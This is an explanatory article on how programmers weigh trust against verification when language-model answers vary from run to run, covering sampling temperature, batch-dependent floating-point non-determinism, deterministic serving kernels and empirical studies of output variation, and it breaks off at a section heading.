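# Verify before trust or trust but verify: how programmers decide when to rely on language model answers that vary from run to run

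## Trust, reliance and the two orders of checking

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text, and programmers use them to write and change code. Programmers have built their working habits on ordinary programs, which usually return the same result for the same input, but a language model can return something different each time. A programmer who has seen one good answer therefore still has to decide how far to act on the next one, and whether to check it before or after doing so.

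Suppose a programmer sends a model a prompt asking for a Python function that removes duplicates from a shop's list of customer e-mail addresses. The model returns a function that keeps the addresses in sign-up order. The programmer loses the window and sends the same prompt in a new one. The new function also removes the duplicates, but it returns the addresses in alphabetical order. Both functions satisfy the prompt, which didn't specify an order. But the shop gives a discount to the first hundred customers on the list, so with the alphabetical version the discount goes to the wrong people, and no error message appears.

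The two answers differ because of how a model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. Once two answers differ in one token, each continues from a different text, and they can become very different. A run is one complete generation of an answer from a prompt. The programmer here has made two runs and encountered non-determinism, which means that identical prompts and settings can produce different answers on different runs.

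### Attitude, act and property

Whether the programmer trusts the model after this is a separate question from whether the programmer uses the function, though people tend to say "trust" for both. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use autopilots, factory controls and other automation, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. It defines reliance as a behaviour. The programmer relies on the function by putting it into the shop's software, regardless of how they feel about it.

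A model's trustworthiness is how well it does the job, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that philosophers and psychologists agree that trustworthiness is separate from trust. They also agree that trust depends on context, so a person may trust someone with one task but not another.

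How much people trust a machine often differs from how much they rely on it. Lee and See adopt a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. A programmer with a deadline may ship code despite real doubts about it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

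Research on software has tended to blur trust and reliance. According to Baltes and colleagues, some studies with co-authors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon treat a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust. The team also searched 2,670 papers from leading software engineering venues and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Of those, three defined it and one drew on an established model. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that software researchers use trust, distrust and trustworthiness interchangeably. A log of accepted suggestions records reliance, but not whether the developer was confident, tired or out of alternatives. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that transcripts, too, show what users typed next but little of what they believed or later decided.

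### Calibrated reliance

Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See plot a person's trust in automation against its actual capability. The diagonal represents good calibration, where trust matches capability. The area above it represents overtrust, which leads people to misuse the automation, and the area below it represents distrust, which leads people to leave useful automation idle.

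Lee and See use the phrases "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance". Calibrated reliance combines the two, applying calibration to the act of relying on a model. It means reliance that rises and falls with how often the model is right on that kind of task. Lee and See likewise want trust to distinguish between a machine's functions, and Khati and colleagues give the example of a developer who relies on a model for routine boilerplate code but hesitates to let it write test cases.

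Over-reliance means relying on the model more than its record on the task warrants, and under-reliance means relying on it less than that record warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is something a person does. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes, perhaps despite having the expertise to act differently. Under-reliance gets less attention, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. It cites research in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even where the model was substantially more accurate than people.

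*The Decision to Verify* judges reliance one answer at a time, defining over-reliance as accepting a wrong output and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. These definitions work well enough in an experiment where the researcher knows the correct answers, but they fit less well when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model is wrong in one run out of fifty on some kind of task, and a programmer accepts every answer because a mistake takes a minute to fix. When a wrong answer eventually comes up, the programmer has over-relied by this definition, despite doing nothing differently. It seems better to judge the programmer's habit against the error rate, which is the share of runs on that kind of task that produce a wrong answer.

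However, an error rate is of limited help in judging a single answer. Lee and See also want trust to follow moment-to-moment changes in what a machine can do, which is close to impossible with a language model because a bad answer often looks just like a good one. *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, an essay from the GPT-4 period by a researcher at the software research company Galois, describes a model that answers a question correctly and then, given the same question in the same context, gets it wildly wrong. The essay calls trust in such a system "ephemeral" and adds that the established statistical methods for measuring accuracy over many samples do not scale down well to the individual query. Inconsistent answers do not reliably make people less trusting, either. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2023 study in which people who searched with ChatGPT reported more trust than people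 who used Google, despite getting inconsistent answers.

A programmer can use the error rate to estimate how often a function will be bad, but can identify the bad ones only by checking. The programmer still has to decide when to check.

### From a Russian proverb to two policies

The Russian saying *doveryai, no proveryai*, "trust, but verify", rhymes in the original and seems to be fairly young. Soviet newspapers used versions of it from 1938, when *Pravda* recommended trusting and verifying as the right way to manage party officials. The writer Suzanne Massie taught it to Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, and he used it so often that English speakers came to associate it with him. On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*,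 quoted the saying again, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting." The treaty allowed each country to station inspectors on the other's territory. Each government committed itself first, and the inspectors then checked whether the other was keeping its word.

Some philosophers would consider "trust but verify" close to a contradiction. Baltes and colleagues describe a line of thought in which trusting someone involves not monitoring them, because a person who keeps watch on someone can be disappointed by them but hardly betrayed. The most common definition of trust in psychology does not require an absence of monitoring.

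Programmers adopted the phrase with less care about whether trust or checking comes first. In *Trust but Verify* (2025), an article for O'Reilly, the software developer Andrew Stellman recommends using a model's output as a starting point and verifying everything before committing it to the project's history. *Vibe Coding vs. Zero-Trust Reviewing* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends nearly the same practice under the opposite slogan, "never trust, always verify", which comes from network security. It requires a human to read, understand and approve every line first.

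The two orders differ more clearly in timing. A use of an answer is consequential if a mistake in the answer could do damage that deleting the answer would not undo. Letting the e-mail function hand out real discounts is consequential, but trying it on a made-up list is not. Under *verify before trust*, the programmer checks an answer before its first consequential use and relies on it only if it passes. Under *trust but verify*, the programmer relies on the answer provisionally and checks it afterwards, in full or by sampling, prepared to reverse or repair its effects.

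Everyday usage is looser than these definitions, and "trust" in both names means reliance. A programmer who thinks highly of a model can still test every function before using it, just as a sceptic in a hurry can ship code before checking it. By these definitions, Stellman's advice counts as verify before trust, provided the uncommitted draft does no harm before the programmer checks it.

### Three cases

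Guardrails AI makes an open-source library for checking what models return. In the 2023 talk *Trust, but Verify*, its co-founder and chief executive, Shreya Rajpal, presents the method as a new way of programming. The library wraps each call to the model and runs every output through checks the developer chose. The program may use the output only if the checks pass. If one fails, the library can send the output back to the model with an explanation of what was wrong and ask again, repair or filter the output with ordinary code, fall back on another system, or decline to answer.

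Rajpal's example is a help-desk chatbot. A customer asks how to change a password, and the model gives a made-up location for the setting. A check against the company's help articles detects the error, the library prompts the model again, and the customer sees only the corrected reply.

A gate is an automatic check that an output must pass before the rest of a program may use it. A method built from gates is verify before trust, regardless of the talk's title. But the library also lets a developer choose to only log a failed check. If the program uses the output anyway and someone reads the log later, the same check is part of a trust-but-verify approach.

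In the next case, a team merges code (adds it to the project's shared version) and then watches it in production, the live system that customers use. This is trust but verify only if the monitoring can reveal the fault. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) states that "You can't verify what you can't observe". A monitor that counts crashes would not detect the shop's discounts going to the wrong customers, but a weekly comparison of discounts with sign-up dates would find the problem in days. A team that has only the crash monitor is relying on the ordering of the list without verifying it, even if it believes it is following trust but verify.

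Baltes and colleagues give reasons to expect this sort of mistake. The damage from bad code appears late and often falls on someone other than the developer who accepted it. Developers may also come to trust the tests and reviews around the assistant instead of the assistant itself, a shift Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". Most merged code has passed some tests, so one piece of code can fall under both policies. The team verifies whatever the tests cover before trusting it, but trusts the rest first and may or may not verify it later.

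A programmer may also read a draft but never execute it. If the programmer learns nothing from the draft and deletes it, there has been no reliance and neither policy applies. If the programmer finds no fault and merges it, that counts as verify before trust, since reading is a check and it came first. The check may still be poor, because the policy specifies only when it happens. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that generated code looks plausible even when it is faulty, because a model works by producing probable tokens, and that this makes faults harder for a reviewer to see.

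The case is less obvious when a programmer reads the draft to learn how a library behaves and then writes different code based on that understanding. Nobody runs the draft, but the programmer has still relied on it, and if it was wrong about the library, the new code is wrong too.

### Why one good answer does not settle the next

Programmers learn early that a test which passes will pass again. Rajpal contrasts a model with a database, where every query for how much a customer spent last month returns the figure that the stored data support. Programmers expect the same consistency from compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that a compiler has to behave the same way every time because a business needs a reliable statement of exactly what its software does. The software developer and author Martin Fowler recalls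 in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and even the bugs would be the same each time.

In ordinary programming, if the same code and input always give the same output, one passing run is enough to show that the code handles that input correctly until somebody changes the code or its surroundings. A passing run of a model is much weaker evidence. If the model gets the e-mail function wrong in one run out of five, the programmer's first run will still be right four times out of five, and a programmer used to checking once will then conclude that the prompt works. Rajpal describes a milder surprise. Her company used models as evaluators and ran one experiment five times with the same parameters and the temperature at zero, but the benchmark scores differed.

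Engineers in other fields have never been able to rely on exact repetition. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, observes that structural engineers build in tolerance for everything they cannot measure, and suggests that language models may put software engineers in the same position. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, later calls this something of a simplification, since parts of software development have long had to deal with non-determinism. His example is distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network and messages can arrive late or in a different order each time.

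The old habit still works for a function that the programmer saves. The saved function is an ordinary program, so if it passes a test today, it should pass tomorrow on the same input. But Fowler notes that storing his prompts in git, the tool programmers use to keep the history of their code, does not guarantee that he will get the same behaviour back. A programmer who deletes the tested e-mail function and asks for it again next month gets a new, untested one.

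## Why the same prompt gives different answers

When the programmer sends the e-mail prompt again a minute later, the input text is the same and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are almost certainly unchanged. The two answers usually differ because of the random choice of tokens, which a programmer can often turn off. Even then, the arithmetic on most servers varies slightly from run to run, which is sometimes enough to change an answer.

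### From scores to tokens

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

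Suppose the model has written the e-mail function as far as the word `return`, and only three tokens could come next. The token `list`, with a score of 2, would begin `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))`, which keeps the addresses in sign-up order. `sorted`, with a score of 1, would begin `sorted(set(emails))`, which puts them in alphabetical order. An opening square bracket, with a score of 0, would begin a longer expression that also keeps sign-up order. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so `list` gets a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

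| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list` | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| `sorted` | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| `[` | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores, divided by the temperature. `list` scores one point higher than `sorted`, so it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Changing the temperature does not change the order of the candidates.

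*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, explains that the software chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and looking up which token's range it falls in. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.67 gives `list`, a draw from there to 0.91 gives `sorted`, and anything higher gives the bracket. Many services also offer a setting called top-p, which keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so a top-p of 0.9 would rule out the bracket here. A seed is a starting number for the generator that makes the draws, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws.

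A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

### How one token changes the rest

Each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once the text reads `return sorted`, the model will probably complete a call to `sorted`, and the function will almost certainly return an alphabetical list, whatever the later draws are. If the model then writes a comment or a test, it will probably describe alphabetical order too, so the finished answer looks consistent and deliberate. In the example, a single draw leads to this result in about a quarter of runs at a temperature of 1.

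Longer answers have more places to diverge. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 100-token answer would have about a 37% chance of using the most likely token throughout, and a 300-token answer about a 5% chance. Many of these differences don't matter to the programmer, such as a variable being called `unique` in one run and `result` in another. Choosing between `list` and `sorted` changes just as little text, but it affects who gets the discount.

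### What temperature does to the answers

Lowering the temperature makes the runs more alike by moving probability towards the tokens that already had the highest scores. This helps the shop, which needs sign-up order, because the share of runs that begin with `sorted` falls from 24% to 12% as the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, and to zero under greedy decoding. A different programmer might send the same prompt but want an alphabetical list for a printed directory, and also forget to say so. For this programmer, the same change raises the share of wrong functions from 76% to 88% and then to 100%. The scores reflect which tokens tended to follow similar text in training, and contain no information about what either programmer wanted beyond what is in the prompt.

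Greedy decoding selects the most probable next token at each step, which doesn't reliably produce the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with a probability of 0.4. If the best continuation after A has a probability of 0.5, that complete answer has a probability of 0.30. If the best continuation after B has a probability of 0.9, that answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding selects A and misses the more probable answer. Hydari and Iqbal also note that greedy text can become repetitive.

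The largest recent study of how temperature changes real code found a limited effect on style. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 352,000 Python programs for 22 machine learning competitions at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. For each pair of temperatures, they trained a classifier to identify which one a program came from, based on how often each of the 500 most common words appeared in it. For Grok, the classifier did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. For Claude, it was more accurate when the two temperatures were further apart, but its accuracy always stayed below 65%.

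Other changes had much larger effects. When Wang and colleagues compared programs by two different models, the classifier usually told them apart very well. When they added an instruction to minimize printed output to Claude's prompt, the classifier separated the new programs from the old ones with 100% accuracy. A programmer who wants a different style of code will probably get further by changing the prompt than the temperature.

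Temperature may still have more than a slight effect on how much runs vary. The classifier measures whether programs at one setting differ *on the whole* from programs at another, and it couldn't distinguish two equally varied collections. A result just under 65% is also consistent with a change that matters. In the e-mail example, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 cuts the share of runs that begin with `list` from 96% to 67%, yet a perfect classifier given only that token would identify the temperature correctly just 65% of the time. A whole program contains many such choices, so the result is consistent with a few shifts of this size but probably not with many. The study also didn't measure whether the programs were correct or test temperature zero.

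Programmers often leave the temperature unset. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source Python projects that call language models and found that 73 left it unset somewhere in their code. The team checked 23 of the scan's alerts for unset temperature by hand and found 19 correct. When the temperature is unset, the model uses the provider's default, which differs between providers and models and may change over time. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users change the temperature. A programmer has to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model, because advice about an earlier version may no longer apply.

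### Why temperature zero can still vary

Greedy decoding does not pick tokens at random, so the same scores always produce the same token. The remaining variation comes from differences in the scores, which lead to a different answer through several steps.

Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The second 4 is lost the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds up enormous quantities of numbers to produce each score.

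The order of addition depends on how many requests the machine is processing. Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that work in parallel. A server collects requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. Each core can compute complete sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle. The software may therefore split one long sum between several cores and then combine the partial results. This saves time but changes the order of addition, which sometimes changes the last digits of the scores.

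The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the programmer can't see or control. The server might return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but when a programmer repeats a prompt, the other requests in the set have changed.

Most of these tiny differences have no effect, because the top-scoring token is usually well ahead. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case at the 280th token of an answer. A score of 24.625 in one run was 24.5 in another, and the top two candidates swapped places. The difference of 0.125 is the smallest step that the 16-bit number format used in the tests can represent at that size. Once that token changed, the rest of the answer changed too.

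Until 2025, the usual explanation was that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the machine adds their results as they arrive, which left out the role of the batch. Simon Willison (2025) writes that he had believed this too, in a blog note that shares its title with the research it discusses. That research, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), argues that the programs that run a model hardly ever add numbers in order of arrival. In the lab's demonstration, a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times and gets results that are identical to the last bit. But when it multiplies one row on its own, the result differs from the one it gets for the same row as part of a full matrix.

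The lab then tested a complete model, the large open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's place of birth. At that point 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Most of the variety must have come from later near-ties, because the first split separated only eight runs from the rest.

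The lab rewrote the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU) to be batch-invariant, meaning that they add up the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. When it repeated the test with these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the lab changed the suspected cause and the variation disappeared.

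*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern across many prompts. The team ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, first one at a time and then in batches of changing size. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they rarely agreed for more than a few tokens in a row.

Answers can vary even when the batch contains a single request. Qi and colleagues found this on Nvidia's H100 GPU, where the default routine for one part of the calculation gave different answers to the same prompt. The variation went away when they switched that routine off. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard software also selects different kernels on different types of GPU, and these add numbers in different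 orders. A provider that runs a model on several types of GPU could therefore return different answers even with the batch size fixed.

A seed doesn't solve this problem, because it fixes the draws but not the scores. In the e-mail example, if a draw falls very close to the boundary between `list` and `sorted`, a slight shift in the probabilities from rounding can change which one is chosen. According to Hydari and Iqbal, some commercial services accept a seed but promise only a best effort at repeatable answers, since the systems behind them can change.

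### What it costs to make answers repeat

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't split a sum to keep every core busy. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test, running on one GPU. A set of 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Other figures come from narrower measurements. The lab puts the loss of speed for matrix multiplication alone at about 20%, while Gond and colleagues found the same kernels up to 63% slower than Nvidia's on the GPU and matrix sizes they tested.

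The approach still spread quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, built on the lab's work. Gond and colleagues found that this mode reduced the number of tokens SGLang could process per second by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. They also point out that one request for a repeatable answer slows every request in the batch. In one test, SGLang was serving 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

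LLM-42, their alternative, adds work only for requests that need repeatable answers. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and withholds them from the user. At intervals it recomputes a stretch of recent tokens in a block of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the fast tokens up to the first mismatch, then takes the recomputed token, discards the rest of the stretch and continues from there. This works because mismatches are uncommon. In the worst of eight workloads, it regenerated about 11% of tokens. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second. Its advantage shrinks when every request needs a repeatable answer, and on one workload it was then 6% slower than SGLang's mode.

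BlockLock avoids the second computation by keeping the batch the same shape. In its main version, the server pads each request to fill a row of fixed width and keeps the number of rows constant. Other users' requests can change, but the kernels always receive a block of the same dimensions, so they add in the same order. Qi and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.5% to 0.8% in PyTorch, a general machine learning library, and 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time.

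Those averages come from favourable conditions, with batches of four requests and short answers. Padding wastes more time when the requests differ greatly in length, and the slowdown was 43.5% for one group of four requests taken from a realistic workload. The guarantee also holds only for one fixed setup, including the batch size. Qi and colleagues haven't yet tested BlockLock on mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their parts. Many of the largest open-weight models are of this type.

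DeepSeek-AI went back to batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model, and put more work into making them fast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kernels for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. One handles a whole sequence on a single processing unit of the GPU, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to keep all the units busy. The other spreads a sequence over several units when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first. The company also replaced Nvidia's standard matrix routines with its own. It calls the overhead minimal but gives no figure in describing the kernels. If that is right, much of the slowdown in earlier work came from unoptimised code rather than batch invariance itself. The company says it built the kernels for debugging, stability analysis and consistency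 between training and use, which is not a promise to customers that the same prompt will always return the same answer.

LLM-42 and BlockLock don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues address this with kernels that add numbers in an order that depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. In their tests, the layers they rewrote gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia hardware, though they left other parts of the model unchanged.

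Only whoever runs the server can apply these remedies. A programmer who runs an open-weight model can switch on a deterministic mode in SGLang or vLLM and accept the slowdown, but a programmer using a commercial service is limited to the settings it provides.

### What else changes when an agent runs

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model can output a command, such as one to read a file or run a test, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. A one-token difference can therefore change what the program does as well as the wording of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The agent then receives different data and bases its next step on them. Even rounding can have this effect. Qi and colleagues saw the function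 call change in 2 of 188 test queries when only the shape of the batch changed.

Agents' answers would still vary if the model were perfectly repeatable, because the model's input changes. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the e-mail function on Monday and sends the same request on Tuesday, after a colleague has edited a file. The model may then receive different text. Its input can also change when a web search returns new results, a database gains a row or a tool takes too long to respond. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the visible request from the full context that the model receives, which can include instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. A test of whether the model is repeatable has to keep that full context the same in every run.

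A change in that context is easy to miss. Cooper and colleagues tested a Llama 3.2 model whose standard template inserts the current date into the prompt. Tests that ran past midnight therefore used two slightly different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts in some comparisons appeared to give different answers on different GPUs, when none would have with the date fixed.

The model can change as well. Providers often offer both a general model name, such as `gpt-4o`, and dated names, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. They can point the general name to a newer version without any change to the programmer's code. Mahmoudi and colleagues found general names in 72 of the 200 projects they scanned. They recommend using a dated name and recording it with each run. A dated name prevents an unnoticed change of version, but not changes in the hardware or software that runs the model.

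### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repetition is most useful for finding the cause of a change. If a team alters a prompt and the output changes, it can't tell from one run on an ordinary server whether the new prompt or chance caused the difference. On a deterministic server, with everything else held fixed, the prompt must be the cause. Automated regression tests, which compare a program's output before and after a change, benefit for the same reason. Gond and colleagues add that repeatable runs help developers of serving software track down faults that appear only with particular batches.

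It also allows a team to replay an incident. If an agent deletes the wrong records, the team can rerun it in a test environment and examine each decision, provided the team kept the full context, tool results, settings and exact model version. Calling a live database again would make it a different run. Auditors may need something similar in finance, healthcare and law, where Cooper and colleagues say that organisations must be able to reproduce a model's exact response. A stored copy of the answer shows what the model returned, while reproducing it also confirms that this model and this input lead to that answer.

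Making the answer repeatable doesn't make it more likely to be right. If `sorted` had the highest score, a deterministic server with greedy decoding would return the alphabetical function every time, and the discounts would go to the wrong customers. The programmer would also learn nothing from running the same prompt again. The answer is guaranteed to repeat only if the prompt is exactly the same. If the programmer adds "please", the model computes new scores, and `list` and `sorted`, which were nearly tied, may swap ranks.

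## Variation, error and unpredictability told apart

A model's answers can all be right or all be wrong, whether or not they vary from run to run. The table shows the four possibilities for the shop, which needs each address once, in sign-up order. Each row gives the key line of Python from two runs of the same prompt.

| Case | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))` | `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))` |
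| Stable and wrong | `sorted(set(emails))` | `sorted(set(emails))` |
| Varying and right | `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))` | `sorted(set(emails), key=emails.index)` |
| Varying and wrong | `sorted(set(emails))` | `list(set(emails))` |

The line with `key=emails.index` removes the duplicates and then sorts the addresses by their position in the original list, which is slower than `dict.fromkeys` but gives the same result. The shop can't use either answer in the bottom row, because one run puts the addresses in alphabetical order and the other puts them in no particular order, since a Python set doesn't preserve order.

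A programmer who learns that a model is non-deterministic knows that the bottom two rows are possible, but not which to expect. A deterministic server rules both out, but the programmer still has to check whether the stable answer is right. The opening example was a mixture, with one right answer and one wrong one.

Unpredictability differs from both variation and error. Code is unpredictable to the extent that the programmer can't tell from the prompt, before the first run, what it will do. If a model's answers vary but always keep sign-up order, the programmer can't predict the exact line but can safely predict the order of the list. With a deterministic model, the programmer can predict that a second run will match the first, but may not have been able to predict the first.

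### Text, meaning and behaviour

Whether two answers differ depends on what one compares. An exact match compares the characters, which takes little computation and no judgement, but it counts a renamed variable as a difference. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used one exact match on the whole response and another on the chosen option alone. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" match only on the second measure. A human reader would ignore the difference, but a program that expects the letter at the start could fail on the first wording.

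Researchers compare the meaning of prose answers by asking people or another model whether two answers mean the same thing. For code, they often compare structure instead, using a syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts. The tree for the first line in the table has a call to `list`, which contains a call to `dict.fromkeys`, which contains `emails`. The tree omits comments and most spacing. However, structure doesn't reliably show what code does. The two correct lines in the table have quite different trees. Adding `key=emails.index` to the alphabetical version is only a small change, but it corrects the function.

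To compare the behaviour of two programs, one runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs, but the result depends on which inputs are chosen. If the test list is Ann, Bob, Ann, the sign-up version and the alphabetical version both return Ann, Bob. A list such as Bob, Ann, Bob is needed to separate them. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always do the same thing. They generate test inputs from each program and run both programs on the combined set. One differing output proves that the programs differ, but if all the outputs match, some other input might still separate them.

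A program's output can also vary when its code stays the same. Python can order the strings in a set differently each time it starts, so a saved copy of `list(set(emails))` can return the emails in a different order from one run to the next. Comparing outputs would then detect variation that doesn't come from the model.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, measured how consistent the same set of answers was in wording and in meaning. They needed to know this because they wanted to trace a model's answer about a long document back to the sentences that support it. They ran each of 500 question-document pairs from three datasets 50 times at temperature zero, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash. They grouped the 50 answers, first by exact match and then by asking a model which ones were equivalent, and recorded the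 share in the largest group.

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, about 3.2% of answers fell outside the largest group when grouped by text and about 1.2% when grouped by meaning, so most differences in text did not change the meaning. For GPT-4o on one dataset, the share was 7% by text and 1% by meaning, but for Gemini on another it was 4% by text and 3% by meaning. Lin and colleagues describe the answers as more than 99% deterministic in meaning, which slightly overstates their consistency, since two of the nine combinations were at 97%.

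The small percentages are uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. When the team tested several models as judges on 2,000 sentence pairs with known labels, the models were right about 94% of the time. Pairs like "2012" and "year 2012" are probably easier to judge, but a judge that errs this often can't reliably establish a difference of one percentage point. The questions were also about documents rather than code, and a program usually has more places to diverge than a short factual answer.

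### Two early studies of repeated runs

The best-known study of variation in generated code found that it often changed what the programs did. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT 829 programming problems from three collections, five times each, at the default temperature of 1. They compared the five programs for each problem by text, syntax tree and test output. They counted two programs as alike if both failed a test with the same wrong output, so the output comparison measured variation, not error.

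No test produced the same output from all five programs on 75.76% of the problems from CodeContests, 51.00% of those from APPS and 47.56% of those from HumanEval, the easiest of the three. On 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, one program passed every test and another passed none. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

These numbers are alarming, but because they require all five programs to agree, they overstate how often a programmer would see any two runs differ. If one run in eight produced a program that crashed on every test, and all the others behaved identically, nearly half of the problems would have at least one crashing program among the five, and so no test on which all five agreed. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

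Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, settings that many people expected to be deterministic. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Much of the variation was only in the text, not in the option chosen. On questions about humorous edits to film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95% of the questions, but it didn't produce ten identical texts for any of them.

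Their results on 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, show that a more stable model can be less accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same answer in all ten runs on 89 questions. It was right all ten times on 34 of these and gave the same wrong answer ten times on the other 55. GPT-4o repeated its answer ten times on only 50 questions, but its median score was 69%, against 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across the tasks, however, accuracy and stability tended to rise together when the prompt included examples.

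### Newer models on small tests

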